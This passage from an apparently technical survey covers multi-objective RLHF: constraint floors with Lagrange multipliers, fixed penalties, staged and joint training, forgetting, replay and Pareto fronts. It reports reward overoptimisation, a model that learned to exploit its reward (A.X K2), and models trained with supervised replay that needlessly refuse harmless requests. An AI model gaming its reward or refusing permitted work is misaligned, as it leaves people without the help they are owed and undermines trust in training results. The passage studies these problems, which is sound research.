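The two most successful methods minimised the distance from the starting model while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. One allowed rewards to rise above that point, while the other required them to stay exactly there, so a reward's multiplier can become negative and push it back down. Both methods beat PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had chosen those weights from ten earlier runs. The method with exact targets finished slightly ahead, possibly because the intent reward kept rising past its minimum in the other method. Maximising the rewards under a ceiling worked less well and was unstable.

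The levels had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but plateau sooner, and setting them 10% too high brought back the overoptimisation. Finding the right levels also required repeated access to the quality measure, which in practice would mean human ratings. A variant that needed only a single run to find the levels still performed well.

This evidence shows that the method can work, but not how often. Moskovitz and colleagues measured quality as the average of six automatic scores, which they chose because those scores would eventually fall as the rewards rose. In a later, less encouraging test, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained Alpaca-7B on small reward models and used a larger one to stand in for true quality. The constraint held the small model's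 reward near its threshold, but the larger model's score kept changing. Two policies can have the same average reward and differ in quality, so a fixed reward level can't reliably show when overoptimisation begins.

### Multipliers that swing

In the running example, a step size of 10 led smoothly to the solution. With a step size of 40, the multiplier never settles. It goes from 0 to 16.4, then 7.3, 2.9, 10.9 and 3.5, and average harmlessness swings between about 0.5 and 0.9. A smaller step size would fix this, because the example assumes that the policy adjusts fully after each update.

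Real policies adjust gradually, which causes a second kind of swing. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy is below the floor, so it is too high when the policy gets there. The policy overshoots, the multiplier falls too far, and the cycle repeats. Li, Ju and Shroff show this in a simplified two-player problem, where one player maximises x · A · y and the other minimises it. If σ is a singular value of A and α is the step size, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from the solution in the corresponding direction by √(1 + α²σ²). This factor is above 1 for every step size, so the players spiral away from the solution.

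Standard theory guarantees only that the average over all training steps approaches the solution, but developers deploy the last checkpoint, which may come from a bad part of the cycle. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that minimum levels in the middle of a reward's range make the swings worse, and that plots averaged over several runs can hide them.

The optimistic method of Li, Ju and Shroff corrects each multiplier update with a prediction. If g is the current shortfall and g′ the previous one, it uses 2g − g′ in place of g. If the shortfall has fallen from 0.10 to 0.04, the corrected value is −0.02, so the multiplier starts to fall before the policy reaches the floor. The full method also predicts the policy's next step. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the last iterate converges to the solution if the optimisation can choose any probability for each answer. When the policy is a neural network,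 they prove that it converges to a region around the solution. The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that clears every floor by some margin.

The multiplier correction was tested on Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The corrected run met the safety constraint at a competitive reward, while the standard run ended with worse safety. But the step sizes were deliberately set high to make the standard method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one used in Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's step size was 12 to 50 times Safe RLHF's. The test therefore shows that the correction tolerates poor settings, but it gives little evidence of the correction's value at ordinary ones.

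### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid the swinging multiplier by keeping the weight constant and applying it only to violations:

(average reward) − λ · max(0, average cost − limit).

If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, the average cost of the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most R/λ. A policy that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so the best policy overall must score at least as well as the best policy that meets the limit. Breaking the limit can raise its reward by at most R, so its penalty can't exceed R. When helpfulness ranges from 1 to 6, a weight of 500 is always enough to keep the excess to at most 0.01.

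That bound is very conservative. In the running example, any fixed penalty above 5.18 would hold the 0.7 floor exactly, but nobody knows that number before training. An oversized penalty is also a problem because it switches on and off as a noisy average crosses the limit, and it overwhelms the helpfulness reward while it is on. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight, which gives up the formal guarantee.

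Human evaluators preferred the model trained with a fixed penalty to the baselines in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its training also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained only on safety labels, so it isn't clear how much the fixed penalty contributed.

### Floors that are too high

Two floors can each be reachable alone but impossible to meet together. In the running example, no mixture of the four answers averages 4 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, since the highest harmlessness possible at a helpfulness of 4 is 0.7. If a team sets both floors, both multipliers keep growing, each at a rate proportional to its shortfall. Because helpfulness has the wider scale, its multiplier grows faster for the same relative shortfall, and with equal step sizes the policy ends up near 3.98 on helpfulness and 0.70 on harmlessness. Nearly all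 the relative shortfall is in harmlessness, so the scale problem that floors were supposed to remove is still present.

A single floor that is barely reachable also causes trouble. At a floor of 0.99, the multiplier is 42 and the policy chooses D, the least helpful answer, about 90% of the time. Helpfulness is still formally the reward to maximise, but harmlessness now dominates the signal.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give a way to anticipate this. Take any policy that clears the floor by a margin ρ. The final multiplier can't be larger than

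(best objective without the floor − that policy's objective) / ρ.

For a floor of 0.9 in the running example, a policy that always chooses D gives a bound of 52 on the multiplier, whose true value is 12.5. If the multiplier climbs past the bound, the updates are unstable or the policy is adapting too slowly. One can check that a floor is reachable by picking the answer with the highest constrained reward for each prompt and seeing whether the average meets the floor after allowing for estimation error. With several floors, a single policy has to meet all of them.

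The experiment works offline, on a fixed set of comparisons, and maximises safety while setting a floor on helpfulness. For each prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF, the policy only divides its probability between two existing answers. The floor is 70% of the way from the reference policy's average helpfulness to the average from always choosing the more helpful answer.

| | Reference, training prompts | Trained policy, training prompts | Trained policy, test prompts |
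|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Helpfulness score (floor −0.647) | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |

Safety improved and helpfulness met its required minimum, except on the training prompts, where it fell short by 0.0006. The same fitted reward models provided the training signal and the final scores, and the policy never generated any text. The result therefore shows that the optimisation works, but not whether people would find the answers safer or more helpful.

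### Floors on a faulty reward

Some errors that have no effect in a weighted sum matter under a floor. If a harmlessness model scores every answer 0.1 too low, the weighted sum ranks the answers exactly as before, but a floor of 0.7 acts like a floor of 0.8. In the running example, this raises the multiplier from 5.2 to 7.0 and lowers average helpfulness from 3.8 to 3.3.

Absolute floors are a particular problem for Bradley–Terry models because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary. Latham and Moharrami point out that a floor relative to the starting policy, such as "at least 0.2 above the reference average", avoids this problem because the zero point cancels out. But a relative floor doesn't show whether the starting policy was acceptable.

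Safety labels help to set the zero point between safe and unsafe scores, though not perfectly. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons in Safe RLHF's training data can outweigh the labels, because five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels. A safe answer can then get an unsafe score just because the other answers were safer. They also found errors that seem to come from keywords. For example, the cost model rated a refusal unsafe when it warned that social engineering is "dangerous and unethical". If training constrains the score from such a model, the multiplier keeps rising until the policy drops the warning words, which reduces helpfulness without making anyone safer.

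A team can allow for random error by raising the floor by the likely size of the error, which lowers the score on the criteria being optimised by roughly the multiplier times the increase. This doesn't cover errors on new kinds of answers. In tests by Dai, Chen and colleagues, a reward model picked the better answer 75.9% of the time when the answers resembled its training data, but only 58.1% of the time when they contained words that were unlikely in that context given the training data.

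### Averages, individual answers and the worst cases

A policy can meet a floor on average harmlessness while some of its answers score badly. If 70% of answers score 1 on harmlessness and 30% score 0, the average is 0.7, which meets a floor of 0.7. In the running example, the policy at the solution still chooses A, which has a harmlessness of 0.2, about 20% of the time.

Averages over prompts can hide failures too. If 90% of the prompts are about cooking or homework and their answers all score 1, a policy can score 0 on every risky prompt and still average 0.9. A separate minimum for the risky prompts prevents this.

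Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to stay below the cost limit, as with a veto. They switched to limiting the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about all possible answers. Pandit and colleagues also limit the average, arguing that a limit on every answer would make training brittle because the single worst violation would drive the training.

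An intermediate option is to limit the share of answers below some score, or to set a floor on the average score of the worst 10% of answers. Three invented policies show how these options differ.

| Harmlessness of the answers | Average | Share below 0.5 | Average of worst 10% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.7 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| 70% at 1, 30% at 0 | 0.70 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% at 0.9, 1% at 0 | 0.89 | 1% | 0.81 | 0 |

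The average doesn't distinguish the first two policies, but both intermediate measures do. The share is easier to add to existing training code. Each answer gets 1 if it scores at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the average of these values must reach, say, 0.99. Unlike the average of the worst 10%, the share doesn't reflect how bad a failure is. But the third policy's rare zeros barely change even the worst-10% average, and a stricter limit on the worst 1% would use only five answers from a batch of 500. The lowest-scoring answers may also include many that the reward model wrongly marked down, so training on them can amplify its errors.

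Two methods replace Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). HC-RLHF (2025) requires a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both still depend on the cost model's accuracy.

### Choosing a floor, and when to use a weight instead

A floor should come from examples. People can label answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and the team can then look for the score that separates the two groups and check that it is reachable. Latham and Moharrami's 70% rule guarantees a reachable floor, but 70% of the available improvement may be more or less than users need.

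The team also has to decide how far a criterion may fall. If the starting model averages 0.95 on harmlessness and the floor is 0.7, training can lower harmlessness to 0.7 in exchange for more helpfulness. A floor near the starting level prevents this. Short trial runs with two or three different floors show how much helpfulness is lost at each. If the multiplier rises sharply from one floor to the next, the higher floor is probably close to the limit of what the model can do.

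Constraints suit criteria that only have to be good enough, such as correct formatting, acceptable length or a low rate of harmful answers. They also help when a reward's scale is unknown or drifts during training, as long as its zero keeps its meaning. A fixed weight is better when every further improvement matters, when the team can state an exchange rate between criteria but not a minimum, or when the scores have no reliable reference level. A team can also give harmlessness both a minimum and a small fixed weight. The total weight on harmlessness is then the fixed weight plus the multiplier, so it still counts after the policy has met the minimum.

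## Training on one objective after another

A team can train on one criterion at a time instead of combining rewards. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so the team can add a criterion when new data arrives without repeating the earlier training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on an Nvidia model, gives two other practical reasons to train in stages. Each stage can have its own training settings, and the hardware spends less time idle because answers within one domain take about the same time to write and check.

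In staged training, the penalty and length of each stage set a trade-off between the criteria, as weights would, but the team doesn't see that trade-off written down.

### How a later stage changes an earlier result

The formula for the exact optimum shows where this trade-off comes from. Suppose the first stage maximises r₁ with penalty strength β₁ and ends at π₁. If the next stage maximises r₂ with penalty strength β₂ and π₁ as its reference model, it ends at

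π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r₂(y) / β₂) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r₁(y) / β₁ + r₂(y) / β₂).

A weighted sum of the two rewards, with weights of 1/β₁ and 1/β₂ and a penalty strength of 1, has the same optimum as the two stages, so in theory their order makes no difference. The choice of reference model matters a lot, because if the later stage uses the original π_ref instead of π₁, r₁ drops out of the formula and the earlier stage has no effect on the optimum.

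In the running example, suppose the starting policy gives each answer a probability of 25%. The team trains for harmlessness with β = 0.2, then for helpfulness with β = 1.

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.50 | 0.70 |
| After the harmlessness stage | 2.07 | 0.92 |
| After the helpfulness stage, with the harmlessness-trained model as reference | 3.84 | 0.69 |
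| After the helpfulness stage, with the starting model as reference | 5.62 | 0.29 |

Harmlessness drops from 0.92 to 0.69 even with the better reference. Joint training with weights of 5 and 1 would have given the same result, so the drop may not be forgetting, even though it looks like it.

Real training can depart from this ideal. It stops before the optimum, and all prompts share one set of parameters, so a change meant for one kind of prompt affects others. The penalty also applies only to prompts in the current stage. If the helpfulness stage contains only cooking questions, the model's responses to dangerous requests can drift without increasing the penalty.

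### Lost abilities and changed preferences

A lower score after a later stage can mean that the model can no longer do something, or that it still can but does so less often. If sampling many answers per prompt still produces good ones, the model has kept the ability and the probabilities have shifted. Two other tests are asking for the behavior explicitly and retraining briefly, where a quick recovery suggests that little was lost.

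Training on a new criterion can shift a model's preferences away from earlier criteria even when they don't conflict. In *Sequential Preference Optimization*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test with four criteria, each rewarding a different marker word, so a model could easily satisfy all four in one answer. After four stages of ordinary DPO, the markers appeared in 10.7%, 1.3%, 0% and 99.7% of answers, in order of training. The model could almost certainly still write the first three words, but each stage had overwritten the habits from earlier ones.

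A model can also lose abilities during training without a change of objective. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites earlier work on mathematical reasoning in which models lost abilities they had acquired partway through training, with forgetting scores from 6.4% to 56.1%. A team should therefore compare several checkpoints from each stage before attributing a loss of ability to the change of objective.

### Four pairs of criteria in both orders

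Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on four pairs of criteria, each in both orders. Each training stage used the model from the previous stage as its reference. Evaluation used the original model as the reference throughout, which keeps the margins comparable across stages. Every margin would restart at zero at each new stage if the evaluation reference changed too.

Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change. The last column comes from the run that trained on the objectives in the opposite order.

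| Dataset | Criterion | Margin after its own stage, then after the other | Accuracy after its own stage | Final accuracy, trained first | Final accuracy, trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.93, then 0.71 | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| | Helpfulness | 0.73, then 0.23 | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 4.05, then 3.78 | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| | Coherence | 0.93, then 0.72 | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
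| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 14.07, then 16.93 | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| | Helpfulness | 0.62, then 1.23 | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 8.20, then 15.11 | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| | Honesty | 5.33, then 13.11 | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

The final models are very similar whichever objective is trained first, which is roughly what the formula for the exact optimum predicts. Across all eight criteria, training a criterion second instead of first changed its final accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points. Much of that could be chance, since there was one run per order and between about 400 and 1,000 test pairs. Taken alone, the margins on HH-RLHF would suggest that order matters much more, because the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% after helpfulness training and the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% in the opposite order.

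The relationship between the criteria mattered more. On HH-RLHF, training on either criterion alone made the other worse. On UltraFeedback, training on instruction following alone already raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%, so the honesty stage mostly continued in the same direction. The instruction-following and honesty labels may largely measure the same quality.

Averages also hid changes in individual pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training while accuracy fell by 9.9 points, so large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness losses were largest among the pairs where the model had been most confident.

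Bhandari and colleagues found little evidence that forgetting occurs because the two criteria push the parameters in opposite directions. They measured the cosine between the gradients of the current and earlier criteria, which would be −1 if the gradients were directly opposed. The averages ranged from −0.007 to 0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles. The size of the parameter change doesn't predict forgetting either, since the second stage moved the parameters furthest on UltraFeedback, where the earlier criterion improved.

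Direct opposition therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause, though the test can't exclude it. The training adjusted about 84 million parameters, and two random directions in a space that large would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001. The measured cosine of −0.007 is small but much larger in magnitude than that, and its effect could add up over hundreds of steps. Bhandari and colleagues suggest drift, unequal signal strength or a lack of exposure to the earlier data as other possible causes. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents in several stages, similarly attributes uneven forgetting to update directions that are only partly aligned.

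### Safety training that lasted

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that helpfulness training mostly didn't undo safety training, although Plaut had expected it to. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Another model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to handle dangerously. One asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. A Qwen model guessed a number and entered it in the patient's record, but after safety training it asked for the dose.

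Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, on safety alone, helpfulness alone, one after the other in both orders, and both at once. The measure of persistence is

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness alone) / (safety after safety alone − safety after helpfulness alone).

Persistence is 0% if the helpfulness stage erased the safety training and 100% if it had no effect on safety. When safety came first, its persistence averaged 84% at both penalty strengths tested. When helpfulness came first, its persistence averaged only 11% and 4% at the two strengths.

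The models ended up close to the safety-only model whichever objective came first, so safety seems to have had the stronger influence in either order, as harmlessness did on PKU-SafeRLHF. Signal strength may therefore matter more than order when one criterion has a much stronger signal. In the marker-word test, where the four signals were about equally strong, the last stage had the most influence. Plaut also can't rule out that safety prevailed because the helpfulness training was ineffective.

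Across all the training configurations, the more safety a model gained, the more helpfulness it lost, and the relationship was roughly linear (R² = 0.77). Training on both criteria at once followed the same trend, even though the training data included attempts that scored well on both, for example by looking up missing information before acting.

The joint training may have had too little data to learn from these examples. It used only pairs of attempts whose average scores differed by at least 2 points. A safe refusal with scores of 3 and 0 has the same average as a reckless success with scores of 0 and 3, so the filter discarded many pairs. Plaut made extra passes over the data to compensate, but these added no new examples. The result therefore doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

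### Ordinary tasks can erode safety

Studies usually find that further training makes chat models less safe, even when the new data is harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code completion, summaries of German news and science questions, in all six possible orders. The share of 240 harmful requests that the models complied with rose from 52.1% to an average of 68.7% for Mistral, and from 5.8% to an average of 33.5% for Llama.

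Llama's final rate depended on the order of training, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1%. It was highest when science questions came last, and the two orders that ended with them averaged 47.7%. When science questions came first, training on them raised the rate to only 10.4%.

These experiments differ from Plaut's in several ways:

- Safety in the chat tests means refusing harmful requests. In ToolEmu it mostly means taking care with legitimate ones, and an agent that asks a sensible question can score well on both criteria.
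- The chat models' safe behavior came from their developers' earlier training on other data. Plaut's models had just learned theirs on the same tasks.
- The later chat tasks contained no harmful requests, so nothing in them exercised refusal. Plaut's two stages used the same set of tasks.
- Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the models to imitate example answers, with no penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Plaut used DPO with the safety-trained model as the reference.

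No experiment has varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The last two are at least consistent with the formula, because training protects only what its prompts and reference model cover.

### Replaying earlier examples

Replay mixes some examples from earlier training into the new stage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 such examples to the 5,000 for each task. The added examples were 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that looked harmful.

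The paper distinguishes two ways of using the same examples. In supervised replay, the model learns to imitate a written refusal or a helpful answer. In distillation, it learns to match the original model's output scores on those examples. The table gives averages over three of the task orders.

| Training | Mistral, complied with harmful requests | Mistral, refused harmless requests | Llama, complied with harmful requests | Llama, refused harmless requests |
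|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the tasks alone reduced refusals of every kind. Llama's refusal rate for the harmless requests on this deliberately difficult test fell from 72.4% to 11.1%. That looks more like a general shift toward answering than a lost ability to recognise harm.

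Supervised replay prevented the erosion but made Mistral refuse about two thirds of the harmless requests, even though the replay examples were only 9% of the training data. A safety criterion can thus come to dominate through a small share of the data. Distillation is gentler because it preserves the original model's behavior, which is useful if that model was already safe. It was much less useful for Mistral, which had originally complied with half the harmful requests.

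Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, so a team that tested only those tasks would have missed the needless refusals. Changing the mix of replay examples can reduce them. In two task orders on Mistral, combined replay with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests cut needless refusals by 11 to 15 percentage points but raised compliance with harmful requests by 1 to 6 points.

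Developers also use replay when training capabilities. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on general instructions, then on science, programming and other specialised tasks, with general examples mixed into the second stage at a fixed ratio.

### Building the earlier criterion into the new stage

Lou and colleagues protect earlier stages by changing the DPO loss. Their method, sequential preference optimization (SPO), maximises the new reward while keeping the earlier reward above a floor. With two stages, the optimum is

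π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp((α · r₁(y) + r₂(y)) / β),

where α sets how much extra weight the earlier reward gets. Since π₁ already contains r₁/β, the total weight on r₁ is 1 + α, compared with 1 for ordinary sequential DPO.

For each training pair, let φ₁ be how much the first stage widened the log-probability gap in favour of the answer that the new criterion prefers, and φ₂ how much the current stage has widened it. The loss is

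−log σ(β · φ₂ − α · β · φ₁).

The model learns more from a pair when the earlier criterion agrees with the new label, which makes φ₁ positive, and less when it disagrees. With α = β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the first update is σ(0.5) = 0.62 if φ₁ is 50 and 0.38 if φ₁ is −50, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO.

Lou and colleagues used SPO to train Llama 2 on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, adding refusals to the data so that the two objectives would conflict. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those from ordinary sequential DPO. At 7 billion parameters, SPO won about 80% of the comparisons on helpfulness and about 41% on harmlessness. In a separate test of 200 safe questions, models trained with ordinary DPO refused between 30.5% and 62.5%, depending on how long the harmlessness stage had run, while those trained with SPO refused none. In the marker-word test, 50.3% of the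 answers from SPO contained all four markers, and none of those from ordinary DPO did.

SPO also beat a model trained on both criteria at once, but the comparison was unfair to joint training. The combined labels prioritized harmlessness and were random when both answers were harmless, so the joint model had little chance to learn what makes a safe answer helpful.

Another way to protect an earlier criterion is to keep its reward in the next stage. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia's developers trained first on human preferences and then on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The checker alone gave full marks to a badly written summary as long as it was short enough, and answer quality fell. For the models that always reason before answering, they switched to a conditional reward:

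reward = 1 + σ(z) if the answer follows the instruction, and 0 otherwise,

where z is the preference model's score, standardised among the answers to that prompt. In the two models trained this way, the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose by 37.8 and 25.1 points. The score on ArenaHard, a test of general answer quality, fell by only 3.6 and 2.9.

### Restricting or repairing the model

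A team can also restrict which parameter changes the new stage makes, for example by removing the part of each update that opposes the earlier criterion. The gradients in Bhandari and colleagues' runs were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that this would often remove very little.

SafeLoRA, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ran, instead compares the weights of the chat model with those of the same model before instruction training. It treats the difference as the direction of safe behavior, and projects an update onto that direction if the update is not similar enough to it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't tune the similarity threshold or measure SafeLoRA's effect on the tasks, so their runs can't show whether it is better than replay.

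Preserving a model's internal representation doesn't guarantee safe behavior. In Mistral, a direction in the internal activations separates harmful from harmless requests. Distillation left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original, but the model still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. Supervised replay changed the direction much more, to a cosine similarity of 0.718, and compliance fell to 1.0%.

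Repeating an earlier stage is the simplest way to restore its gains, but it can undo some of the later stage's gains. If the two criteria conflict, their scores may go back and forth. Alternating between shorter stages reduces these swings, and in the limit it amounts to joint training.

Several developers now repair losses by distilling from earlier checkpoints. The model writes an answer, and a teacher that was good at that kind of prompt evaluates each token:

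advantage = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(model's probability of the token).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.25, the advantage is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. Distillation thus provides feedback on every token instead of one score per answer. In a test by Yang and colleagues, 52 steps of distillation raised the ArenaHard score on difficult prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, while reinforcement learning from a preference reward reached 80.7 after 160 steps. However, the distillation needed a teacher that had already been through such training, which the 52 steps don't include.

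The mix of prompts and teachers now determines how much each criterion counts, as the weights did. Performance on a criterion can still decline if it has few prompts or a weak teacher, and the model will copy a teacher's faults along with its strengths.

### What developers do

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 disagree on the order.

| Recipe | Order after supervised fine-tuning | Main reason |
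|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade, December 2025 | human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, code, software engineering | general skills before specialised ones |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, March 2026 | instruction following, a mixed stage, distillation, human preferences, long documents, code, software engineering | start with the stage that harms others, then repair the harm |
| A.X K2, August 2026 | instruction following, human preferences and tool use together in every stage, with safety added later | training on one criterion at a time led the model to exploit its reward |

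*Nemotron-Cascade* argues that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the model trains on its own answers and the rewards for different domains overlap. Its results support this only in part. In the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, preference training raised one coding score by 10.7 points, although its prompts contained no programming problems. But the instruction-following score (IFEval) fell from 66.3% to 45.5%, and recovered only when the next stage trained on that skill.

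An alignment tax is a loss of capability caused by alignment training. In this case, preference training made the model better at mathematics and code but worse at following precise instructions. A single average over all the benchmarks would have hidden that loss.

Three months later, Nvidia reversed the order of the first two criteria. Yang and colleagues found that instruction training lowered human preference scores, while preference training with a new reward model barely affected instruction following, so they put instruction following first. In the earlier project, that order had given much worse results for the model that could answer with or without reasoning. Since both the reward model and the training data had changed, neither order is probably a general rule. Yang and colleagues also say that the best order depends on the model's behavior.

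They also chose between joint and separate training case by case. Science questions, tool use and structured output shared a stage because training on them together made none of them worse and their answers took similar amounts of time to check. Training on long documents stayed separate because adding other domains had lowered unrelated scores. Most stages had no KL penalty, but the preference stage, which lasted only about 30 steps, had a small one to protect other abilities.

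*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) moves further toward joint training. Its developers found that a model trained on one capability alone learned to exploit its reward and got worse at behavior that training stage did not cover. They combine the main reward with a format reward using Liu and colleagues' GDPO. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) notes that joint training keeps every domain present but requires the training system to handle many kinds of rewards and checks at once.

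Other developers train separate specialists or stages and combine them at the end. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from specialist models. *GLM-5* (2026) ends with distillation from earlier stages, because training on one objective after another had gradually weakened older skills. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and then distillation as the standard approach. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compares the options for small models in social settings such as negotiation. Sequential reinforcement learning can improve on the specialists, but every setting needs another full stage, while distillation reuses specialists that already exist. Averaging the weights of separately trained models is a shortcut that takes less compute.

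Each of these reports describes what worked for one model. They rarely compare training in stages with a well-tuned run that trained on all the objectives at once and used the same amount of computation, so they are better evidence about which problems occur than about which order is best.

### Choosing between stages and joint training

Joint training is the better default when the criteria conflict on the same prompts, because the team can state the trade-off and measure it. Training in stages makes more sense when the criteria use different prompts, need very different amounts of computation, or become available at different times.

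1. Train briefly on each criterion alone, starting from the same model, and measure every criterion after each run. Five criteria need five short runs, whereas testing every order would need 120 full ones.
2. Read the results in pairs. If two criteria help each other or have no effect on each other, train them together or in whichever order is cheaper. If A harms B but B doesn't harm A, train A first. If each harms the other, train them jointly with explicit weights or a floor.
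3. Before each new stage, set the largest acceptable fall on every earlier criterion. If the stage uses DPO or a KL penalty, make the model from the previous stage its reference.
4. Mix in prompts from earlier stages. For safety, include harmless requests that look harmful as well as harmful ones.
5. After every stage, measure every criterion on the same held-out prompts, and save the checkpoint. Use generated answers as well as log-probabilities, and count harmful compliance and needless refusals separately.
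6. If a criterion falls too far, sample more answers to see whether the ability remains. If it does, try a shorter stage, more replay or distillation from the saved checkpoint. If the same criteria keep undoing each other, switch to joint training.

The short runs in the first step can miss some interactions between objectives. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training from the original model left helpfulness accuracy almost unchanged at 51.4%, because the model had not yet learned any helpfulness that it could lose. The same training after a helpfulness stage cut helpfulness accuracy from 67.3% to 57.4%.

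The records from the fifth step form a table with a row for each stage and a column for each criterion. Small changes between rows may be noise, because a score near 50% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The table should also include a row for the starting model, because several small losses, each within its limit, can add up to a large one.

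## Finding a range of trade-offs and choosing among them

With weights, floors or stages, a team has to choose a trade-off before it sees the resulting model. If the team can't say in advance how much helpfulness it would give up for harmlessness, it can train several models with different trade-offs, compare how they behave, and then choose one.

An outcome is undominated if no other attainable outcome is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of undominated outcomes. (This sense of the word has nothing to do with one reward dominating the training signal.)

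### What a weighted sum can reach

We can extend the running example with a fifth answer, E, which has a helpfulness of 3.4 and a harmlessness of 0.75. E is undominated, because A and B are less harmless and C and D are less helpful. But no weighted sum of the raw scores ranks it first. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and w on harmlessness, E beats B only if w is above 12, and beats C only if w is below about 2.7.

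Papers on combining rewards often generalise from cases like this. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it well known that fixed weights can miss solutions where the front is concave (bends inwards). Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to weighted sums for language models in *ParetoHqD*.

The claim holds for single answers, but training produces a policy, which can give different answers with different probabilities. A policy that gives B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 3.6 on helpfulness and 0.78 on harmlessness, which beats E on both. If two policies have average rewards m₁ and m₂, a policy that follows the first with probability t and the second otherwise averages t·m₁ + (1 − t)·m₂. Every point on the line between two attainable points is therefore attainable, so the attainable averages form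 a convex set. The front of a convex set never bends inwards, and every point on it has weights under which no other point scores higher. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reaches a similar result for decisions over many steps, where the front lies on the boundary of a convex shape with flat sides.

A smaller problem is that on a flat side of the front, the weights don't determine which policy training will find. At a harmlessness weight of 5, for example, B, C and every mixture of them tie. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, but that the weights sometimes give poor control over the result. A KL penalty removes the ties. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show in *SURF* that under standard conditions each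 set of weights then has exactly one best policy, and that sweeping the weights covers the whole front when it is measured in rewards minus the penalty.

When a weighted sum does miss part of the front, the cause is one of these:

- Restricted models. Qiu and colleagues give an example where weighted sums miss some of the best deterministic policies, which always act the same way in the same situation. A network that shares one set of parameters across all prompts can't reach every mixture either.
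- Imperfect optimisation. For non-convex problems, finding a Pareto-optimal solution is NP-hard in general, as Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, point out. Training can get stuck under any formula.
- Preferences that are not linear in average reward. Suppose every answer needs at least 3.2 on helpfulness and 0.72 on harmlessness. Only E qualifies. The mixture of B and C passes on average, yet each of its answers fails one test. A reward of 1 for passing both tests would express this preference, and a weighted sum could include that reward.

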